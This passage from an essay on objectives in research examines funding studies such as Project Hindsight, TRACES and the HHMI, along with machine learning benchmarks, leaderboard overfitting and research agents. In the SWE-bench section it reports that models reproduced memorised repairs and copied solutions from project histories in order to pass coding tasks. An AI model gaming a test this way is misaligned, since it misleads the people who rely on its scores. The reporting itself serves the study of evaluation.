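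Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object that these bonuses measure the wrong thing. Schmidhuber is one of the group. A reward computed from a model's own output shows how varied the output is, but the model never has to predict how the world will respond. They would reserve the word "curious" for an agent that does four things:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
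2. It improves those predictions from what it observes during the task.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
4. It retains what it learned after the text it was working with is gone.

A language model arguably already learns during a task, since its predictions improve as results accumulate in its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but argue that the usual agent still chooses its actions to complete the task and loses the improvement when the context fills up. AgentDiscover's database might meet the fourth condition because it outlasts each session, but the agent picks experiments to raise a score. Amayuelas and colleagues also propose, but haven't yet run, tests that don't require looking inside the model. For the third condition, a researcher would check whether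 the agent prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and whether that preference disappears when the curiosity signal is switched off.

Curiosity can trigger a search instead of serving as a reward. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that is uncertain about an unfamiliar phone app looks up information about it. The agent isn't rewarded for uncertainty, so it gains nothing by staying uncertain.

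Two of the systems that Amayuelas and colleagues discuss come closer to their definition. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment behaves, revises them as it gets results, and chooses actions that it expects to be informative. Prediction error worked best as its reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. This is consistent with the results on noisy televisions, since the better reward depends on how much randomness the agent faces and how accurately it can measure its own improvement.

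AutoDiscovery applies the idea to research on existing data sets. A language model rates its belief in a hypothesis before and after running an analysis. The reward is the Bayesian surprise, the information gain for that hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that belief is a single probability. A result that raises it from 0.6 to 0.9 gives a reward of 0.33 bits, and one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 gives 2.5 bits. The larger shift may reflect a discovery, a coincidence in the data, or a mistake in the analysis, and the reward is the same in all three cases. A search that tests thousands of hypotheses on one data set will find many coincidences, and those that contradict a well-founded belief will get the largest rewards. Testing each surprising result on data that the search has never used would expose many of these coincidences, but someone has to set those data aside before the search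 begins.

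## Directed and undirected research in the record of science

When governments pay for research, they choose between directed research, in which the funder names a result it wants, and undirected research, in which scientists pursue questions because they want to understand something. If Stanley and Lehman are right, directed research should do well when the result is close to what people already know and badly when it is far away. In the 1960s, two American agencies paid for studies of where useful technology had come from, and the studies reached opposite conclusions.

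### Twenty weapon systems and five inventions

The Defense Department conducted the first study, described in the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight Final Report* (1969). Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. For each one, they identified science or technology that its predecessor had lacked and traced it back to the people who had produced it. They divided this work into "events", each running from the conception of an idea to the first demonstration that it could work. They found 710 events and estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

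*Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science* by Sherwin and Isenson, counted the events in science and technology that contributed to new weapon systems. Of these events, 91% were technology and 9% were science, and only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science. About 61% of the events were aimed at a specific weapon requirement, and over 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. The article also reported that only 10% of the innovations behind a new system already existed when engineers designed its predecessor. According to the National Academies, Congress and the armed services reacted quickly to the preliminary findings, and tighter controls on defence research followed.

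The National Science Foundation, whose mission includes funding undirected research, commissioned a reply. In *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology traced the development of the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, magnetic ferrites (a material used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules by trapping them in frozen gas.

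| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| What the teams traced | 20 military systems, most with a predecessor | 5 civilian innovations |
| How far back they went | 1945 | the 1850s |
| Where most of the credit went | 61% of events aimed at a specific system requirement | about 70% of events were "non-mission" research |

Critics blamed Hindsight's low share of undirected research on its starting date, and the TRACES figures allow a rough check. Twenty years before an innovation appeared, 70% of its non-mission events had already happened, but only 38% of its mission-oriented ones. If 70 of 100 events were non-mission, a team that looked back only 20 years would find 21 of those 70. It would also find between 19 and 30 of the other 30, assuming development work came no earlier than mission-oriented research. The non-mission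 share would then be between 41% and 53% instead of 70%. With a ten-year window it would be between 26% and 48%. The window therefore matters a great deal, but it can't bring the share near Hindsight's 0.3%.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from definitions. Hindsight's teams called basic research undirected only if it wasn't clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission. The TRACES teams counted research as non-mission if the scientist was seeking knowledge without special regard for its use. Semiconductor research done out of curiosity but funded by a defence programme could therefore be directed in Hindsight and non-mission in TRACES. Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), add that each TRACES team classified its own events without a detailed common scheme. They also defend Hindsight's time window,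 because its records contain fewer events from the early years, which suggests that going further back would have added few.

The two studies also examined different kinds of advance. Hindsight compared a new missile with the old one, whereas the video recorder had no close predecessor. Most of the work behind the short steps was directed and most of the work behind the new inventions was undirected, as Stanley and Lehman would expect. But this is weak support for their view, because both studies, like the flatworm and vacuum-tube examples, started from successes and so cannot show how often directed or undirected projects succeed. Counting events also gives each one the same weight, and the philosopher Karl Kreilkamp objected in 1971 that one of Hindsight's few events from basic science was the transistor.

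### Two findings about stepping stones

In at least three of the projects that Hindsight's teams studied, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 aircraft, development began after assurances that the necessary knowledge was in hand, and the assurances were wrong. For Lance, about 41% of the events happened after development had started. The engineers had judged from experience, and the more advanced the proposed system was, the further they had to extrapolate. These cases bear on the standard reply to the example of Apollo, which is that the stepping stones were already in place.

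All three projects still produced a working missile or aircraft. I suggested testing ambitious goals by having experts list the unsolved steps beforehand, but that now looks harder to do, since these experts would have listed too few. The projects' success also suggests that a project can succeed despite many missing steps if its engineers know how to look for them. Engineers can tell what kind of problem a missing alloy or guidance component is, which nobody in 1900 could have done for whatever was missing between the vacuum tube and the computer.

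The teams also identified four bodies of scientific work that many of the systems relied on: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistor technology. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail the problems design engineers faced and the limits of existing technology. The research resembles novelty search with a well-chosen description of behaviour, and neither "directed" nor "undirected" describes it well.

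The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering was more careful about its study than many who used the results. It warned that the study had not examined the role of basic science, and doubted that anyone without knowledge of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor by looking for a smaller, sturdier amplifier.

### Scientists who are allowed to fail

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third. It worked, and when he applied for renewal four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared the 2007 Nobel Prize for this work.

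In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) ask whether funding rules can make risky research more common. They compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. A standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years, pays for a project with defined deliverables, and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds people rather than projects. It typically appoints investigators for five years and usually renews them at least once, and they can drop a line of work whenever they like. The first review is lenient, and those who lose their appointment get two more years of funding.

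Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. There was no list of runners-up, so they used a comparison group of 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and still depended mainly on grants from bodies such as the NIH. To make the groups comparable, they estimated each scientist's probability *p* of a Hughes appointment from factors including high-impact papers published as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, field and career age. They then weighted each prize winner by *p*/(1 − *p*) to estimate the effect on those appointed, so a prize winner with an even chance of appointment counts fully and one with a 10% chance counts for a ninth.

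Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than their own least-cited paper from before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign of riskier bets, but I don't think the figures show that, because flops rose about as much as total output and so the proportion of papers that flopped hardly changed. The proportion in the top 1% rose by about 41%. Counting flops may also miss experiments that failed outright, since these may never produce a paper. The papers' subject keywords are better evidence of exploration, because they were newer for Hughes investigators than for the comparison group and changed more after their appointment.

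The weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records. The institute's judges looked closely at each candidate's plans, and may have spotted promise that a count of papers misses. Hughes funding is also generous, and the title of Hughes investigator may itself attract citations and better students. Azoulay and colleagues try to separate these explanations from the effect of the rules, but acknowledge that they can do so only partly. When Hughes investigators applied for NIH grants between 2003 and 2008, review panels gave them worse scores than the comparison group, despite their stronger records. This suggests a real difference in taste between the funders, with panels perhaps disliking exploratory proposals, but the investigators may instead have put less work into applications they didn't depend on.

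This is probably the best-known evidence that looser goals produce better science, but NIH grantees of this kind choose their own topics too. The differences are in how long scientists have, how serious the consequences of failure are and whether they can change their plans. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that scientists should be allowed to abandon an objective, not that they should work without one.

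### What happens when the funder picks the topic

A study of NIH grants comes closer to measuring the effect of choosing a topic. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) linked more than 365,000 grants from 1980 to 2007 to later patents. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced a paper that a patent later cited. Grants for basic research were about as likely as grants for applied research to produce work cited in a patent. This suggests that basic research has practical value, but not that undirected research is more productive than directed research. A citation also shows only that a patent's author or examiner thought a paper relevant, and is weak evidence of how much the paper contributed.

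A later study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat used quirks in the NIH's funding rules that give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to between two and three additional private-sector patents, roughly half of them for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. A disease is a loose objective, and the scientists were mostly free to decide how to pursue it, but an agency that counted only patents for the intended disease would still have missed about half of the total.

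Moving scientists to a topic is also expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied calls in which the NIH names a subject and sets money aside for it. He measured how much less likely scientists were to apply the further their earlier work was from the subject. Getting a scientist to change direction even slightly took a large amount of expected funding. The maze algorithm has no equivalent expense, since no one has to learn a new field or buy new equipment for a network to produce offspring. But Myers also found that the targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the cost.

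The clearest causal comparison of named topics and open calls comes from a US Air Force programme of small research contracts for companies, which for a time ran both kinds of competition side by side. Conventional calls specified what the Air Force wanted, while open calls let firms propose anything they thought it could use. *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), by Howell, Rathje and colleagues, compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, which are likely to be similar in other respects. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital and to have the military adopt its technology. Winning a conventional one had neither effect, and mainly made firms more likely to win further contracts from the same programme.

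This is good evidence that a buyer can ask for the wrong thing, but weaker evidence about discovery, because many of the open winners were adapting products they had developed for other customers. The Air Force was also widening its pool of applicants, although Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness mattered apart from who applied.

### Cautious choices

Scientists may keep to familiar topics even when funders set no objective. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used millions of biomedical abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking any two that appear in the same abstract. A new paper can add a chemical, link two chemicals for the first time, or revisit a known link. Adventurous papers were rare, and the mix of paper types changed little over the decades.

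Innovative papers were more likely to be highly cited, but the extra reward did not make up for the risk of having nothing to publish, so on these numbers it is sensible for scientists to be cautious. Evidence from winners of major prizes suggests that those who take the risk do so in the hope of extraordinary recognition. The main objective in a scientist's daily choices may thus be to build a career, with publications as the proxy metric, and that objective remains when a funding agency stops setting topics.

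In a companion paper, *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues examined how this caution affects the efficiency of discovery. They modeled scientists choosing pairs of chemicals to test, with a preference for well-connected chemicals and for pairs already close together in the network. They fitted the model to the pattern in published papers and patents, then ran thousands of alternative strategies on a sample of the network. The real strategy was efficient early on, when the important chemicals still had many undiscovered connections. Once the field had matured, riskier strategies discovered the same connections with far fewer experiments. Publishing failures would also have helped, since other scientists would not have repeated them. Meanwhile, scientists' actual choices were becoming more conservative.

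The model treats every connection as equally valuable, although a real discovery about insulin may be worth a thousand connections between obscure compounds. A strategy therefore scores well by covering the network quickly. Novelty search looks best by a similar measure, so it is unsurprising that cautious strategies did not score best. The result that the best strategy changes as a field matures doesn't obviously depend on the assumption of equal value, and it gives a reason to expect that one fixed policy will be wrong at some stage.

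### Funding what divides reviewers

Stanley and Lehman would set aside some grant money for proposals that sharply divide reviewers. Grant panels usually rank proposals by their average score, which favours those that everybody finds fairly good. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal 4, 4, 4 and 3 out of 5, and another 5, 5, 1 and 1. The first wins, with an average of 3.75 against 3. If every expert likes an idea, it probably lies close to what the field already believes, and if every expert dislikes it, it is probably bad. Disagreement suggests that the idea is at the edge of what the field knows how to judge.

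Hindsight's teams examined a sample of important scientific contributions from people whom their field didn't recognise as experts at the time. Typically, the scientist's peers knew about the work but disagreed sharply about whether the approach had merit, and the scientist then left the group and found funding elsewhere. The Hindsight report concludes that every field needs several sources of funding. But the teams started from weapons that worked, so their sample left out dissenters who found new funding and turned out to be wrong.

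Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) tested the idea more directly in *Do Funding Applications Where Peer Reviewers Disagree Have Higher Citations?* They compared reviewers' scores for 227 funded applications, all reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, with citations to the resulting papers. Applications with better average scores earned more citations, and disagreement between reviewers made no difference. This counts against the proposal, but because every application had won funding, the sample probably contained few that half of the reviewers had hated. Citations may also favor the consensus that Stanley and Lehman want to escape.

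Some funders have tried a version of the proposal. Since 2017, the Villum Foundation in Denmark has run a scheme in which reviewers read applications without the applicants' names, and each reviewer can use a "golden ticket" to fund one application whatever the others think. Both the ticket and Stanley and Lehman's rule protect ideas that an average score would eliminate, though the ticket requires one enthusiast and the rule requires a divided panel. To find out whether golden tickets work, a funder would have to divide its money at random between them and ordinary rankings and follow both sets of projects, including the failures.

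### From mazes to laboratories

The claim about selection is the part of the argument that applies best to science. A panel that ranks by consensus discards some of the stepping stones, as Capecchi's reviewers would have done if he had obeyed them. But a misleading score does less damage in science than in a maze, where one score determines which networks survive. A scientist whom one agency rejects can apply to another, or spend money from an approved project on an unapproved one, and others can still find the idea in the literature. This protection weakens as funders become more alike and monitor spending more closely.

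The claim that a search should ignore the goal applies much less well to science. Undirected scientists do not judge their work by its novelty alone, and according to Foster and colleagues they hardly seek novelty. The most useful science in Project Hindsight came from people who had no fixed target but knew what engineers needed. No laboratory can run as many trials as novelty search needs.

None of these studies compares the pursuit of the same scientific goal with and without an objective. Azoulay and colleagues compared two groups that both chose their own questions, the Air Force study compared firms, and the studies of patents compared grants that differed in many ways besides their objectives. A funder could make the comparison by randomly assigning researchers from one pool to a call that names a result or to one that doesn't, with equal money and patience for both. The funder would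 then have to wait, because non-mission research in the TRACES histories was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation. An evaluation after five years would strongly favor the directed call.

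## Benchmarks as the shared objective of machine learning

Something like half of that experiment has taken place in machine learning. From the 1950s to the 1980s, American agencies gave researchers in artificial intelligence large grants and little supervision, and let them choose their own questions. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and publication data to describe how rival camps formed around different theories of intelligence, their projects fell short of the early promises, and funders cut the money. The US government then pushed the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. The field's most dramatic progress came afterwards, but this was one field with no control group, and computers became much faster over the same decades.

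The government's tool was the benchmark, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces to the Common Task Framework of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The paper lists four parts of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a measure of success, and a public ranking. In MNIST, one of the best-known benchmarks, a program trains on one set of images to recognise handwritten digits, and its score is the percentage it gets right on another set.

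### How a ranking organises a field

In a typical competition, the organisers publish the test questions but hold back the answers. Entrants can learn about the answers only by submitting guesses and seeing their scores. A high score brings prize money, and *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) also describes it as a form of scientific capital, which the field uses to rank its members' contributions.

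These incentives make the field behave much like the hill climber in Karpathy's loop, with each researcher starting from the best published method. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) also describes model development as optimisation, and argues that benchmarks influence both where the search starts and which changes count as improvements.

A search guided by a benchmark score can go wrong in two ways. The score may stop measuring the ability that researchers care about, in which case they need a better test. Or the score may still measure that ability well, but researchers stop looking at anything it doesn't reward, which a better test of the same ability wouldn't fix.

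### Learning the answers from the score

If researchers fixed all their methods before anyone saw a test result, even a modest test set would give reliable scores. With *k* methods and *n* test items, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*). For a million methods and 10,000 items, there is at least a 97% chance that every score is within three percentage points of its true value.

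The guarantee disappears once people use earlier scores to design later entries, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far an entrant could take it on a test with yes-or-no answers:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit whichever answer most of the kept lists gave.

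Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 500 random lists on a 4,000-item test would produce a final entry scoring about 58%. It would get only 50% on new items, because the entrant has learned nothing about the problem.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how much the leaderboard reveals. It compares each entry with the entrant's best published result and updates that result only if the new one is better by a set margin. With a margin of 0.01 and a best published error rate of 0.24, an entry with an error rate of 0.233 changes nothing, while one with 0.226 lowers the published rate to 0.23, rounded to the nearest hundredth. The published error can fall at most about 100 times, so entrants learn little however often they submit. The Ladder's worst-case error grows in proportion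 to (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), compared with √(*k*/*n*) for an ordinary leaderboard under the attack above. Going from a thousand entries to a million multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by about 32 but raises the Ladder's bound by only 26%.

Blum and Hardt then applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real entries from a competition on the website Kaggle. The ranking hardly changed, because the entrants had not overfitted much. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people who use a test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats their old one already more or less follow the Ladder's rule. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items the Ladder needs to protect against overfitting grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls.

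### A second ImageNet test

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the most important benchmark of the 2010s, and researchers reused its test images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much this reuse had undermined the benchmark. They collected 10,000 new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could, with photographs from the same website and period and labels checked by paid workers. They then ran old and new models on these images.

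| Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (a method from before deep learning) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, a loss Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. But the models' ranking barely changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. If the field had been tuning its models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning.

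Recht and colleagues conclude that the scores probably fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because of overfitting. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the scores almost exactly matched the originals. Whether a model reaches 83% accuracy, or human level, therefore depends on how researchers cleaned the data, but the ranking of these models mostly doesn't.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) examines why benchmarks work and sets out the critics' case against them, including Goodhart's law, overfitting and results that transfer badly to the world. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes in a text about the book that machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statisticians had prescribed locking them away. According to the bookseller Agenda Bookshop, Hardt finds that the main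 scientific product of a benchmark is the ranking of models, not the evaluation of individual models.

A benchmark can rank models correctly even when some of the answers in its key are wrong. If a share *q* of the key to a yes-or-no test is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy *a* will score *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*a*. When 10% of the key is wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 82% and 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a related result from Hardt's group. When the people labelling the data are unreliable, it is best for benchmarking to collect just one label per item, presumably because the effort is better spent on labelling more items.

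All of this assumes that the faults affect every entrant alike. Rankings are much less robust when some entrants have an advantage.

### Unequal entrants

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored about two standard errors above its true level, so private testing works much like controlling many accounts.

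Access to data was also unequal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of all Arena data, and that even limited additional data could improve a model's relative performance by up to 112% on a test set drawn from the Arena. Such gains come from learning what Arena users prefer, which may or may not make a model better at other tasks.

Some coding benchmarks contain flawed problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from SWE-bench that engineers had screened for fairness, and hidden tests check whether a model has repaired each fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82,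 which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so any fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that nobody had requested. Because OpenAI picked problems that a model had failed, the audit was more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones.

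The ranking could have survived those flaws if they had only lowered everybody's score, but the tasks came from public code that companies also use for training. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original repair, or details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning contained a detail from the software's later release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, while the best score on the benchmark had risen by 6 points in the previous six months.

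OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with human supervision flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, while a separate team of engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an independent audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of the cases are unsolvable.

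By then the best model was passing 80.3% of the public tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that a model could pass with an incomplete repair. Apart from those, OpenAI's pipeline counted about 23% of the tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. If no model could pass these fairly, the highest fair score would be about 77%, so the best model must have passed some tasks that it had no fair way to pass. Lucky guesses about names could explain some of these passes, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

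### A sound score and a narrow field

Recht and colleagues' result is reassuring about what ImageNet measured, but it doesn't show what researchers neglected while working on it. Koch and colleagues used Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine learning papers and their datasets, to look for concentration in dataset use. They grouped 26,691 papers into 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task. The coefficient, often used to measure income inequality, is 0 when a task's papers use all its datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one.

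The median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60 by 2020. A task with five datasets could have this coefficient if they were used 56, 22, 12, 6 and 4 times. After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Researchers also used datasets made for other tasks. These accounted for 57.8% of dataset uses in the median task, although plenty of datasets existed for the task itself. Only 7.49% of image generation papers used datasets made for that purpose. Whoever makes a popular dataset therefore influences what other groups count as progress. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets were funded exclusively by companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

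Some concentration on shared datasets is useful. Koch and colleagues point out that a community has to work on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and that large datasets are expensive. Researchers who share a dataset also don't necessarily share ideas, since a hundred different methods could compete on ImageNet. Showing that ideas have narrowed too would require evidence about methods.

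Koch and Peterson call machine learning an epistemic monoculture, meaning that, like a farm with a single crop, it is very productive but has given up variety. The field has concentrated on ever-larger deep learning models, while several other approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) relays their explanation that benchmarks reward predictive accuracy, which deep learning can reliably improve with more data and computing power. Methods get no credit for being easier to explain or cheaper to run. Koch and Peterson argue that when careers depend on record scores, the "safest research choice" is to make small improvements to proven methods.

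A simpler explanation is that the other methods lost because they were worse. There are good reasons to want accuracy from a tumour detector. Dehghani and colleagues ask how much progress the same time, talent and computing power would have produced with a different class of models. That is the right question, but nobody can observe the answer.

The choice of winner on a benchmark is sometimes arbitrary. SuperGLUE averages scores across eight language tasks. Dehghani and colleagues took more than 55 models and recalculated the ranking for all 70 possible selections of four tasks. Six different models came first at least once, and almost 60 of the 70 selections gave a different order for the top three or top five places. Averaging also favours models that do reasonably well on every task, since a model that is superb at seven tasks and poor at the eighth may lose to one of these.

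This seems to contradict the stable rankings on ImageNet, but the two studies changed different things. Recht and colleagues kept the same task and used new images, while Dehghani and colleagues changed the mix of tasks. A ranking can be reliable for a given set of tasks and still depend heavily on who chose them. The top models on SuperGLUE may also be so close that small changes reorder them. In that case, picking the wrong one does little harm at first, but more later if everybody builds on it.

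*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title for another selection effect, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues from examples in the history of computing that this can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. Koch and Peterson similarly credit deep learning's victory to large datasets and faster computers more than to any major intellectual advance. Hooker expects the effect to get worse as manufacturers build chips for particular kinds of model. A researcher with an unusual idea then has to get through a long stretch of low scores while each experiment costs more.

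*Position* (2026) proposes judging papers by their ideas, with experiments designed to test each idea, instead of by small gains on a leaderboard. This change would reward more kinds of work. But someone would have to judge the ideas, and disagreement over how to do that contributed to the field's collapse in the 1980s.

### What shared tests achieved

According to the linguist Mark Liberman, cited in the course notes *Pre-read*, DARPA began to use common tasks because language technology had a credibility crisis and the agency needed a way to tell what worked. With a shared test, researchers could agree on which system made fewer mistakes even if they disagreed about what language or intelligence is. Koch and colleagues add that shared tests lowered the barrier to entry, because a small group could use a dataset that a rich institution had paid for, and that researchers could learn whether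 a method was an improvement without waiting for slow peer review.

Deep learning itself is the best example. In December 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues presented AlexNet, a neural network that made far fewer errors on ImageNet than earlier methods. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats it as the widely acknowledged start of the deep learning era. Until then, many researchers had looked down on neural networks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that changing their minds took striking results on a test everybody understood, and that without such benchmarks the change might have taken many more years.

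Objectives do not always make a field more conservative. A fixed objective can protect an unpopular idea, provided that the idea already scores well on it. A panel of experts in 2011 would probably have ranked neural networks low, just as Capecchi's reviewers ranked his third project low, but benchmark scores did not depend on expert opinion.

That condition gives Stanley and Lehman a reply. Neural networks were decades old by 2012, and a few researchers had kept developing them through years in which they won few competitions. ImageNet showed that the approach was ready, but a field that had strictly followed its benchmark rankings in the 1990s and 2000s might have abandoned it before then. So the history supports using benchmarks to recognise a good idea late in its development, but it is much weaker evidence that a benchmark would have led anyone to the idea.

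Koch and Peterson criticise the monoculture but go further in defending benchmarks. They argue that machine learning made its most dramatic progress largely because it gave up its autonomy, and that this challenges the belief that science needs undirected research. The reply about neural networks weakens their conclusion but doesn't refute it, since the field did progress very quickly while most of its researchers were trying to raise benchmark scores.

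### Benchmarks that last months

According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the ImageNet competition ran from 2010 to 2017, and among the models that Recht and colleagues tested, the best accuracy rose from AlexNet's 56.5% to 82.9% by 2018. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These scores can't be used to compare the benchmarks' difficulty, but they show how quickly a benchmark can now saturate, meaning that the top scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish the models.

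Fast turnover of benchmarks should reduce adaptive overfitting, since people have less time to learn the answers. It might also reduce narrowing, because no group can spend a decade on the same dataset. But Dehghani and colleagues observe that people commonly replace an exhausted benchmark with a variation or extension of it. SWE-bench Pro, for example, was harder than SWE-bench Verified, but it took its tasks from software projects in the same way and had many of the same flaws. A group that moves from one to the other is still working on the same question.

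Quick replacement also leaves less time to discover whether a test is sound, and that time was one of the benefits of concentration. A more radical idea is the dynamic benchmark, to which people keep adding examples that current models get wrong. Hardt's group has proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. A test built from the failures of today's models is also, in a sense, still organised around those models, because it rewards repairing weaknesses that a different approach might never have had.

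Before the current rush, language processing researchers created more of their own datasets than researchers in other areas, with a median of 76% made for the task in hand, and borrowed far fewer. Koch and colleagues found that concentration on a few datasets rose more slowly there, although the exact trend depended on the statistical model. Yet the transformer design took over more completely in language processing than in any other area. Most of the models that Dehghani and colleagues ranked on SuperGLUE were transformer variants. A steady supply of new tests did not keep the methods varied, probably because nearly all of the tests rewarded accuracy that improves with scale.

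## How research agents behave with a score and without one

A research agent is easier to study than a whole field because it logs every experiment it runs. He et al. found that their research loops gained at least twice as much on the score they were optimizing as on unseen tests. They also used the agents' logs to check whether optimizing a score narrows what an agent tries.

### Different lines, the same idea

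He and colleagues gave their agents four tasks: training a small language model from scratch, tuning a model to follow instructions, tuning one to solve school mathematics problems, and rewriting the program that prompts a model whose weights stay fixed. The models being improved were small, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The agent proposing the changes was far more capable. In the main runs, it was Claude Opus 4.7.

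They measured the variety of the agent's edits in several ways. Surface diversity is the average text difference between pairs of the last 20 accepted edits, measured as the share of characters that must change to turn one edit into the other. Semantic diversity is based on a one-sentence description of each edit's purpose, not on its code. A program converts these descriptions into vectors, placing similar meanings close together, then groups the vectors into clusters and counts the clusters that have gained a member in the last 20 iterations. A third measure sorts edits into nine categories, such as optimiser settings, architecture and data, and calculates how evenly the last 20 accepted edits are spread among them.

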